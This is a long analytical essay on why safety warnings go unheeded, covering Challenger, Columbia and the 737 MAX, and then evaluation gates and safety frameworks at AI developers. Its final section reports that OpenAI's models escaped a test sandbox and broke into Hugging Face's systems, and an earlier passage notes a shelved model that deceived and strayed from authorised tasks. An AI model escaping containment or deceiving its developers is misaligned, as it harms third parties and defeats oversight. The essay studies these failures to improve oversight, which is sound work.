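The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had tried the evening before to stop the launch.

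The forecast for Challenger's launch time was about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and hot gas had got past a seal on that flight. On a conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion the night before a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

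Thiokol's staff asked to leave the call for five minutes and were off it for about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing, using a sketch and photographs, until they saw they weren't persuading anyone. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

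By some of the standard criteria, this was a fair hearing. The engineers had presented their evidence at length, and Hardy testified that nobody had stopped anyone from making a point. Boisjoly told the commission that he'd had his say and that managers were entitled to hear an engineer and then decide. He thought the decision was wrong but saw no point in going further. Theories of voice predict this kind of acceptance, which here helped end the objection. Boisjoly later judged the process more harshly, and in *Ethical Decisions* he calls the managers' private discussion an "unethical decision-making forum".

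The hearing did not apply a consistent standard. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night its engineers had to show that the boosters would fail. Boisjoly couldn't put a number on the danger because he still lacked data he had been trying to get since October. Under the usual rule, missing data would have been a reason to wait. Lund testified that he did not notice the reversal until days later.

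The most senior people who could have stopped the launch never heard the argument. After an earlier call that afternoon, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager had advised telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme, but the deputy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich late that night about rough seas that would delay the recovery of the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings. He thought the issue was one for his own level and had already been resolved, and no launch criterion covered it. At five in the morning, his subordinates told Marshall's director that Thiokol and Marshall agreed there was no problem, without mentioning the disagreement. The director testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

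### How a fault became normal

In July 1985, after a seal failed on an earlier flight, NASA's managers imposed a launch constraint that could have grounded the shuttle, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich and his superior at headquarters did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Staff followed the formal review procedure for Challenger and produced several inches of paperwork with no mention of the O-ring problem.

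The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that over several years, experts at NASA had come to treat the risk as acceptable by repeatedly tolerating unexpected results, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she also blames "structural secrecy", in which information fails to pass between the layers of a large organisation. The Presidential Commission's shorter account is that managers at NASA and Thiokol at first didn't see that the joint was faulty, then didn't fix it, and finally accepted the danger.

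Each step can look reasonable because people compare it with the last one. Suppose an AI developer has a limit of 2 successes in 200 attempts but releases a model that scored 3, with a written explanation, and nothing bad happens. The next model scores 5, and the one after that 7. When the engineer finds 9, her colleagues may see a small increase over a number they have already accepted.

A run of good luck is also weak evidence. Mulloy pointed out that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing criteria. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been 4% on every launch, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been

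0.96²⁴ ≈ 38%

and none of those launches had been as cold.

Vaughan's account does not fit well with the hypothesis that fair process makes organisations safer by getting staff to follow rules willingly. Mulloy's waivers were official decisions, not workarounds, and staff who fully respected the review process could have approved every one. Greater respect for the rules would not have helped unless someone also noticed how far the exceptions had departed from the original rules.

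### What Columbia repeated

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the wing. Engineers and managers had become used to foam loss. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) records that foam may have come off on every mission, and that one part of the tank had shed it on 10% of the flights with usable pictures.

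Staff saw the strike on Columbia's wing on film on the second day of the flight, but AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*, a guide for chemical engineers, notes that shuttle managers could not be convinced it was a hazard. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit to show that there was a danger, but managers called off the request because they wanted evidence of danger first. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff, whose job was to provide a check, were silent.

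In both accidents, NASA had accepted a known fault for years, and engineers who worried about it had to prove their case with data they didn't have. These facts hold whether or not Vaughan's theory is right. The similarities are striking, but they aren't independent support for her theory, because she wrote most of the chapter that compares the two accidents.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They are harsh on Boeing, but much of the report is based on the company's own emails and surveys.

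Managers put countdown clocks in the room where they held technical reviews. The head of the programme called the clocks an "excitement generator" and recalled a mantra about the value of a day. Several engineers wanted synthetic airspeed, a system that estimates speed from other instruments and might have helped one crew recognise the faulty sensor. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might require pilots to train in a simulator.

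In 2016 Boeing engineers asked what would happen if MCAS received false readings, and whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Some of these questions came from an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who checks designs on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Colleagues dismissed the concerns or failed to resolve them, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

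Boeing surveyed more than 520 people in this delegated inspection programme in November 2016. Of the authorised representatives who answered, 39% thought they had experienced undue pressure, and about 31% had experienced it more than once. Yet 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report such pressure, so better training in the procedure could hardly have helped. In a later draft survey of the FAA's own safety staff, 49% believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason why employees don't report them. Expecting no action seems to have discouraged staff at least as much as fear did, although the two questions differ.

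In June 2018 Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the aircraft, wrote to the general manager asking for a halt to production. He said the workforce was exhausted and schedule pressure was leading employees to bypass established processes, "deliberately or unconsciously". The general manager replied the next morning that quality came first and schedule second. Pierson waited more than five weeks for a meeting. At the meeting, he said the military would stop in such conditions, and he recalled being told that the military "is not a profit-making organization".

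The stakes help explain that reply. Committee staff put the profit on the MAX at $624–780 million a month at peak production, or roughly $20–26 million a day. A pause would only have delayed much of that profit, but it would also have disrupted suppliers and airlines. Boeing kept raising output. Pierson retired early, and after the first crash he wrote to the chief executive, the company's lawyers and the whole board. The lawyers talked to him, but the board never answered. Committee staff found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash. His case therefore shows how Boeing treated a request to stop, but does not show that stopping would have saved lives.

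The Senate Commerce Committee heard whistleblowers describe "relentless" schedule pressure on the same production line. It also heard from an employee at the engine maker GE Aviation who had to prepare engines for tests and then run the tests on the FAA's behalf. An AI developer creates a similar conflict of interest if the team that trains a model also decides whether it has passed its tests.

| Warning | Who knew | Whom they told | Who could have acted | Reply |
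|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-rings in the cold, 1986 | Thiokol's engineers | Thiokol's and Marshall's managers | Those managers, and Aldrich above them | A long hearing, then a reversal |
| Foam strike, 2003 | Engineers studying the launch film | Shuttle managers | Shuttle managers | No hazard, so no photographs |
| False readings to MCAS, 2016 | Boeing engineers, one of them representing the FAA | Colleagues at Boeing | Boeing's programme managers and the FAA | Dismissed or left unresolved |
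| No synthetic airspeed | Boeing engineers | Boeing's managers | The chief project engineer | Too costly, and a risk to the training plan |
| Exhausted workforce, 2018 | Pierson | The general manager, and later the board | The general manager | Reassurance, but no pause |

Most of these warnings reached somebody who could have acted. A hotline or a shorter reporting chain might have gotten the O-ring warning to Aldrich and the MCAS questions to the FAA, but it would have done little for Pierson, who had already told the right person. Nearly all the people in the table were willing to speak, which is what fair process is supposed to encourage, but they lacked a listener who would accept the consequences of stopping work.

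### Safety climate and job demands

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined earlier studies of what predicts safe behaviour and accidents. Workers' knowledge of how to work safely and their motivation to do so had the strongest relationship with safe behaviour. Safety climate followed closely, whether measured as each person's own view or as a group's shared view. The group's shared view of safety climate had the strongest relationship with accidents and injuries.

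That makes sense if accidents depend on what several people do, as they did at NASA. But averaging a group's answers also removes individual variation, which tends to make correlations larger. Accidents may also partly shape climate, since people who have just seen a colleague hurt are likely to think less of their employer's commitment to safety.

Workplace safety researchers distinguish compliance with mandatory safety rules from participation, which covers safety behaviour that is often voluntary. At an AI developer, passing an evaluation gate is mostly compliance, and mentioning a vague doubt is participation. Christian and colleagues expected knowledge to matter more for compliance and motivation more for participation.

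*Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) compared job demands, such as hazards and complexity, with job resources, such as autonomy and support. The most important demand differed between industries, but a supportive environment explained the most variance in all of them. This suggests that support might also matter at AI developers, an industry nobody has studied yet. However, a supportive environment is a broad category, and fair procedure is at most one part of it.

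The evidence on pressure is mixed. *The effect of challenge and hindrance stressors on safety behavior* (2012), a meta-analysis, covers challenge stressors, which are demands such as a heavy workload that people can also see as a chance to achieve something. These stressors had almost no relationship with compliance or injuries, but were associated with slightly less safety participation and slightly more near misses. *Behaving safely under pressure* (Bronkhorst, 2015) surveyed more than 6,000 Dutch healthcare workers and found a direct link between work pressure and less safe behaviour. A good safety climate somewhat reduced the harm.

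If the pattern in the meta-analysis applies to AI developers, staff approaching a launch would still complete required safety checks but give informal warnings slightly less often, and compliance records would look normal. The effects were small, but the studies mostly measured ordinary workloads, and few of the workers could have delayed a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Why people don't use the right to stop

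Many companies in oil, gas and construction give every worker stop-work authority, the formal right to halt a job that looks unsafe. This right is of little use when people have convinced themselves that the job is safe. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had stop-work authority. On 20 April 2010 a pressure test on their well gave abnormal readings, but the people in charge of the test accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. The well blew out that night, killing 11 people.

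The delay caused by stopping is another obstacle. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) took the title of their study of stop-work decisions from the remark "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done." The person who stops a job also risks being wrong. Suppose a worker halts a job whenever she sees a 5% chance of serious harm. If her estimates are right, about 19 of every 20 such stops will prove unnecessary. If her managers treat those 19 as mistakes, she will soon wait until she is nearly certain of harm, which may be too late to prevent it.

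Toyota's factories avoid part of this problem by giving workers a smaller first step than asking for a shutdown of the whole line, which was Pierson's only option. A worker pulls a cord to summon a team leader, and the line stops only if the two can't fix the fault in time.

Airline crews have trained for decades in speaking up to their captains, but many crew members still don't. In *Silence That May Kill* (2012), the psychologists Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote asked 1,751 crew members about occasions when they could have raised a safety concern. The crew members reported staying silent about half the time. First officers and pursers (who lead the cabin crew) were silent most often, and captains least. The main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure. People may misremember such occasions, so the exact share is uncertain, but the reasons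 are plausible because a first officer has to fly the rest of the day with the captain she has just contradicted.

This helps explain why nobody objected at the end of the Challenger call. When everyone on a call is asked at once whether anyone disagrees, an engineer who objects has to contradict their own employer in front of its customer. Boisjoly testified that nobody had polled him. Asking each engineer by name would have let them answer honestly without defying anyone.

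### Just culture

People also keep quiet about their own mistakes. Just culture is the practice of separating honest error from reckless conduct when disciplining staff. European aviation law defines it as a culture in which front-line staff aren't punished for actions that fit their training and experience, but can still be punished for gross negligence and wilful violations.

An engineer would be safe from punishment for loading the wrong settings file and reporting the mistake, but not for deleting a log to hide a failure. Rerunning a test until it passes is harder to classify if half the team does it. The psychologist James Reason popularised a substitution test, in which a reviewer considers whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that situation. Where a bad practice has become normal, the answer is yes, so the individual is rightly spared, but the company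 still has to deal with the practice.

The best-known evidence comes from Danish air traffic control. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to make incident reports confidential and protect the people who file them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 to about 980 in a year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international aviation safety group. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection may not explain the whole increase. Nor does the increase show that safety improved, because reports help only if the authority acts on them.

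Critics such as the safety researcher Sidney Dekker ask who gets to draw the line between error and recklessness. If managers draw it after an embarrassing failure, staff have reason to doubt that they will treat a junior engineer and a vice president alike. Applying procedural justice, through a panel that includes the engineer's peers and a right of appeal, would answer some of this criticism.

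Just culture protects people who admit to errors, but Boisjoly and Pierson hadn't made any. They disagreed with their superiors about a risk, and people in that position depend more on their managers' restraint and on legal protection when they report it.

### What carries over to AI developers

Aviation has outside supports that an AI developer can't create by itself. The FAA licenses pilots and certifies aircraft designs, while no American regulator has to certify an AI model before release. A pilot who refuses to fly can point to duties that come with her licence, whichever airline employs her, but the engineer with the failed test has only her employer's policy. American pilots can also report incidents confidentially to NASA, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A developer can promise not to punish its staff, but it would need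 an independent body to give them a similar way to report incidents outside the company.

These supports are easy to overrate. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with regulations, and Boeing employed the people who checked the design for the FAA. An outside regulator adds little if it relies on staff who feel they can't pass on bad news.

Settled engineering standards matter more. Mulloy could argue that the O-rings broke no launch criterion because nobody had written one for the temperature of the joint. Such gaps were unusual at NASA but would be common at a company testing for abilities that no earlier model had. Past experience is also a poorer guide for AI developers. NASA's engineers could recover a booster and see soot behind the seal, whereas a developer may never learn that someone misused its model. Normalisation of deviance could therefore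 go further at an AI developer before anything interrupted it.

Stopping is sometimes easier for AI developers, however. Pausing a test or a training run delays research and wastes computing time, but it doesn't leave half-built aircraft outside a factory. Developers can still find it hard, as OpenAI's 2026 decision not to stop an evaluation suggests. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights have been published or stolen. Stopping is therefore easiest early, before anyone has announced a release date.

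The practices that need no regulator transfer best. A developer can require proof that a model is safe enough to release, and wait if data is missing. It can make each exception to a threshold expire after one release, and show the next reviewers the original limit alongside the latest score. When managers overrule an engineer, they can send their superiors her objection, in her own words, along with the decision. Whoever approved the launch after her 9 successes would then have to read why she opposed it, and couldn't later testify that nobody had told them. No controlled trial has tested these practices, and the case for them rests on a few well-documented failures. But each would cost a developer far less than a day of Boeing's production.

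## Evaluation gates at AI developers and how they hold under release deadlines

A developer's own safety framework mostly determines whether a failed test delays a release. The process is much the same at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff test the model, other people review the results, and senior people decide whether to release it. The companies differ in who can overrule that decision and in how much their top leaders hear about disagreements.

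### From test result to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Under the April 2025 version, a release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel that OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms, judges whether the model has reached a danger threshold. It can ask for more evidence, such as tests by outside experts.
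3. If the model has reached the "High" threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the protections and the remaining risk. The panel then recommends release, more testing or stronger protections.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
5. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

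The panel only advises, and leadership can decide without it, because OpenAI did not want the panel to be able to "filibuster". OpenAI also asks the panel to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. The company documents the panel's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations. OpenAI doesn't separately require a record of minority views, so the engineer's objection to launching after 9 successes might never reach the board.

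OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, requires the company to write down its reasons whenever it accepts a risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead with a model. If they chose to go ahead with one that needed stronger safeguards, they had to send their decision and the feedback from staff to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. An engineer's written objection could therefore reach people above those who had overruled her.

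Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 around regular risk reports. The current version (2026), in force since July, has rules on how the company chooses outside reviewers and what access they get. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a separate review before staff start using a new model internally. It also includes Claude's review of one risk assessment, which can hardly count as independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

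The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities. Staff run tests meant to warn them before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, they prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The company then releases the model only after the appropriate governance body accepts the argument.

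The table compares the three using the criteria of fair procedure.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Preset thresholds plus "holistic judgment" | Thresholds, some revised during 2026 | Preset levels with discretionary wording |
| Freedom from bias | Leadership appoints the panel and decides | Executives decided under the 2025 rules; the 2026 rules provide for outside reviewers | Company bodies decide |
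| Accuracy | Automated tests, and deeper ones if the panel asks | Risk reports, with rules for external review | Early-warning tests and a safety case |
| Correctability | The board can reverse a decision | The board and trust saw key decisions first under the 2025 rules | Little detail on who can overrule |
| Representation | Any employee can raise a concern about how the company applies the framework | Staff feedback went to the board under the 2025 rules | Little detail |
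| Honest explanation | Summaries for staff on request, and published reasons for major releases | Published reports, with redactions | Aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

Freedom from bias looks weakest at all three companies, because the people who decide whether to launch are also responsible for revenue. Correction mostly comes from above, and none of these procedures gives engineers a right to appeal before the launch date. A board can reverse a bad launch only if somebody tells it about the disagreement, and in the Challenger case nobody told Aldrich that engineers had objected.

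### Scoring the frameworks

In the most detailed comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

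| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 75% |

Governance had the largest gap between the typical company and the combined best practices, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting what others already do. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

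Anthropic leads OpenAI only because of its governance score. Across the other three areas, OpenAI averages about 33% and Anthropic about 29%. The researchers scored Anthropic's 2025 policy, which has since been rewritten, so its governance score may be out of date. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third, and the researchers disclose this conflict of interest.

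A company can score well on speak-up culture and still have weak governance, as xAI did with 75% for speak-up culture and 16% for governance overall. An employee there might be able to report a breach safely but find that no one has a clear duty to act on it.

The researchers state that they assessed only documents, which don't show whether a company does more or less than it has written down. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The study also checks whether a company has a process, not how good the process is, so a company can score well even if it sets a threshold far too high.

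California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. Boeing made about that much profit every hour on the 737 MAX at peak production, so the fine alone is unlikely to hold back a major release. The fine may also encourage companies to write vaguer promises, which are harder to break.

### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post reported two months later that staff had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said a week had been enough to complete them but admitted the schedule was squeezed. The company denied cutting corners.

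OpenAI did run the tests, but the testers could tell from the party invitations which answer the company expected, much as employees at Boeing could from the countdown clocks. A tester who found a failure on the sixth day would have had to ask the company to cancel a launch that everyone already knew about. In terms of the earlier inequality, the company had made complying harder without changing any rule.

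In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but a specialist needs time to find out whether a model can help with a difficult laboratory procedure. OpenAI's revised framework requires the automated tests before every covered release and leaves the slower expert tests to a panel's judgement. A model could therefore pass after a few days of testing without anyone breaking a rule.

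Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, who may have been the most dissatisfied. In the GPT-4o case, though, a representative of the preparedness team confirmed the main fact. Neither report suggests that anyone hid a failed test. The testers seem to have followed the rules in the time they had, so these cases are weak evidence about whether staff thought the rules were legitimate, but better evidence that a company can weaken a gate while everyone complies with it.

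### Gates that stopped something in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model designed to work on one task for a long time had passed an evaluation gate, then failed during staff use in ways the existing tests had not detected. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). A fairer review beforehand would probably not have helped, because nobody yet knew about these failures. It did help that the company treated the earlier pass as open to correction.

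The next difficulty arose when a model reached a threshold sooner than expected. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond at that level. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the threshold.

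OpenAI had to work out much of its response while the threshold already applied. It treated missing proof of safety as a reason for caution, slowed its training and demanded stronger evidence that its models were behaving as intended. NASA's managers, by contrast, had treated a similar lack of proof as permission to launch Challenger.

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had problems with deception and with keeping to authorised tasks.

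This is the clearest public case of an evaluation gate holding against a planned release date, but it offers little evidence about fair process. There is no public information on how the testers reported their results, whether anyone pressed them to soften the findings, or whether they thought the review was fair. Executives may have stopped the release because staff trusted the process and reported candidly, or because the results were too bad to dispute.

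A dispute about OpenAI's safety staff makes the case harder to interpret. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and described the change as streamlining ahead of a stock market listing. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

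Both accounts say that separate senior people are responsible for separate dangers, but they disagree about whether a single team still exists. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) and articles in other outlets repeat one newspaper's report that the team was disbanded, so they add no independent evidence.

If the engineer's reviewer belongs to the team building the model, he has more to lose from a delay, but he may also understand the model better, and a shared head of safety outside the team could protect him. The company still blocked a release about two months after the reported reorganisation, but one case is not enough to tell whether smaller concerns now get lost between the specialists.

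In November OpenAI described a staged process with separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and a review before a model moves to the next stage. The earlier framework already covered some models that only staff used, but the main decision under it came just before release. An earlier review is easier to obey and lets engineers raise doubts months before the deadline. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, which suggests they have had some effect, though this is the company's own account.

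### Changing a rule while it applies

A company can also get past a gate by changing its requirements. Under the 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

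OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards prevent less harm once a similar unprotected model is available elsewhere. Suppose its safeguards would prevent 10 serious attacks a year if its model were the only one of its kind. If a competitor releases an unprotected equivalent, attackers might use it for 8 of those attacks, and OpenAI's safeguards would prevent only 2. The safeguards are as much of a burden as before, so it is reasonable to ask whether they are still worth keeping.

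These clauses can let the least careful company set the standard. Suppose most developers have safeguards of strength 10 and one releases a model with safeguards of strength 4. Every other developer with a similar clause could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the first. Attackers would then have many weakly protected models to choose from, including some more capable than the first one. SaferAI researchers raise the same concern about frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

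*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report, linked the clause to growing competitive pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead describes the overall revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements and clearer guidance. The clause at least requires a public announcement, so staff could find out if leadership had used it.

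Anthropic has made a larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, moved away from that kind of commitment. In April's version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, but this doesn't give employees a promise they can ask the company to keep.

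Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gives a personal defence of the move away from "hard commitments". He expected it to upset some people, but pointed out that the policy had always allowed revision. The policy had also included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

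Even if employees accept all of that, a dropped promise could affect them in the same way as an inconsistently applied rule. If the engineer has seen the company drop a promise when it became hard to keep, she may expect it to drop the limit of 2 successes in 200 too, which gives her less reason to delay her own team's launch for it. Nobody has measured whether framework revisions have this effect on staff, and most of them may not read the revisions closely enough to care.

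Anthropic revised its policy three times in the 29 months before version 3.0 and four times in the 19 weeks after it. These counts overstate the increase in pace, because some of the later changes were clarifications. Anthropic also publishes every version with the changes marked, so employees can check what has changed.

A rule that can never change is also a bad rule, because correctability requires a way to fix a mistaken threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's framework dated back to 2023, when the models were far weaker. Staff might well think less of a company that made them enforce a test everyone knew was obsolete.

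When a company changes a limit matters more than how often it does so. Suppose the company raises the limit from 2 to 10 in January, with a written explanation, and the engineer's model scores 9 in March. She may disagree with the new limit, but the company did not change it for this launch. If the company instead raises the limit the day after she reports the 9, she would be right to doubt its reasons, even though they might be just as good.

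By that standard, a change Anthropic made in May 2025 looks bad. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that about a week before the company activated stronger protections for a new model, it narrowed the security those protections required. They no longer had to stop theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process the model's weights. The narrower requirement may have been sensible, because such employees are very hard to guard against, but Anthropic adopted it just before the original would have taken effect.

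xAI's case is similar. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

Who can propose a change also matters. At OpenAI, the people who may propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework include the Safety Advisory Group, several heads of department and the executive leadership. The staff who run the tests are not on the list, although they are likely to be the first to notice that a threshold is wrong. OpenAI must publish its reasons for material changes within 30 days. A company could go further and apply a change to a model that already has test results only if the change makes the rule stricter.

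### Whether a profit-seeking company can keep its gates

A sceptic could argue that these details don't matter. Training an advanced model costs so much that only companies with large revenues or eager investors can keep doing it, and a company that often delays releases will lose customers, money and researchers to those that don't. On this view, only companies that relax their gates to meet deadlines will eventually remain at the frontier, and no internal process, however fair, can change that.

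A simple calculation shows when this should happen. Suppose a 30-day delay would cost a company $10 million a day, or $300 million in total. Releasing the model now carries a 5% chance of a disaster. If the disaster would cost the company $10 billion, the expected loss is

0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million

and it should wait even if it cares only about profit. But if most of the damage would fall on other people and the company would lose only $2 billion, the expected loss drops to $100 million and profit favours release. These figures are invented, but they show that a safety gate is most needed when the danger is mainly to outsiders, which is also when a company gains least from respecting it.

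Events in 2026 show that evaluation gates can hold. OpenAI cancelled a planned release. It also added permanent monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

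A sceptic can explain each of these decisions by self-interest. OpenAI's models had recently broken into another company's systems, so a second public failure would have been very damaging. A model that deceives its users and strays from its instructions is also a worse product. The delay was also short. By 17 November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models.

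When Anthropic stopped releasing new models, Artificial Analysis ranked its Claude Fable 5.2 first, and the company could still sell that model. As of 5 December 2026, the pause had lasted less than a week. We will learn more about it if a competitor overtakes Anthropic before the pause ends.

If every decision to wait counts as self-interest, though, no evidence could count against the objection. It is more useful as a prediction about which gates will fail. If it is right, gates should hold when customers would notice the problem, the company is under scrutiny, or a delay would do little to help competitors. They should fail when customers can't see the danger and a competitor is about to launch. The GPT-4o tests fit this prediction fairly well, since the dangers they covered would hardly have bothered an ordinary user. Most of the 2026 cases met at least one of the conditions that make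 it easier for a gate to hold, so they do not test the harder situation.

The public record also misses many of the gates' successes and failures. Outsiders rarely hear when a company quietly delays a model, or when somebody reruns a failed test until it passes. Stronger evidence that gates hold would be a case where one stopped a profitable model because it endangered only outsiders, for example by helping with a biological weapon, while a competitor was selling something similar.

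The objection is also incomplete, because executives can weigh a 5% chance of disaster only if someone tells them about it. If the engineer reruns her test until it passes, they will see a risk close to zero and release the model, even if they would have waited after seeing the 9 successes. Fair process can therefore matter even in a company that cares only about profit, because it affects whether executives hear bad news in time, though it can't make them care about harm to others.

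The companies seem to accept that limit. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government interventions that "shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with what the models can do. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps. If a law held every developer to the same tests, a company that delayed a release would lose less ground to its competitors, and the engineer's managers could accept her report more easily.

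## Security and escalation in practice: OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times in the seven weeks before the break-in. Sabin (2026) writes that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of them (*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). For each decision, the question is again whether staff didn't know the rule, couldn't follow it or chose not to.

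Outsiders know about these decisions mainly from a technical report and a summary that OpenAI published on 26 August, and a New York Times article a month later.

### Warnings about monitoring

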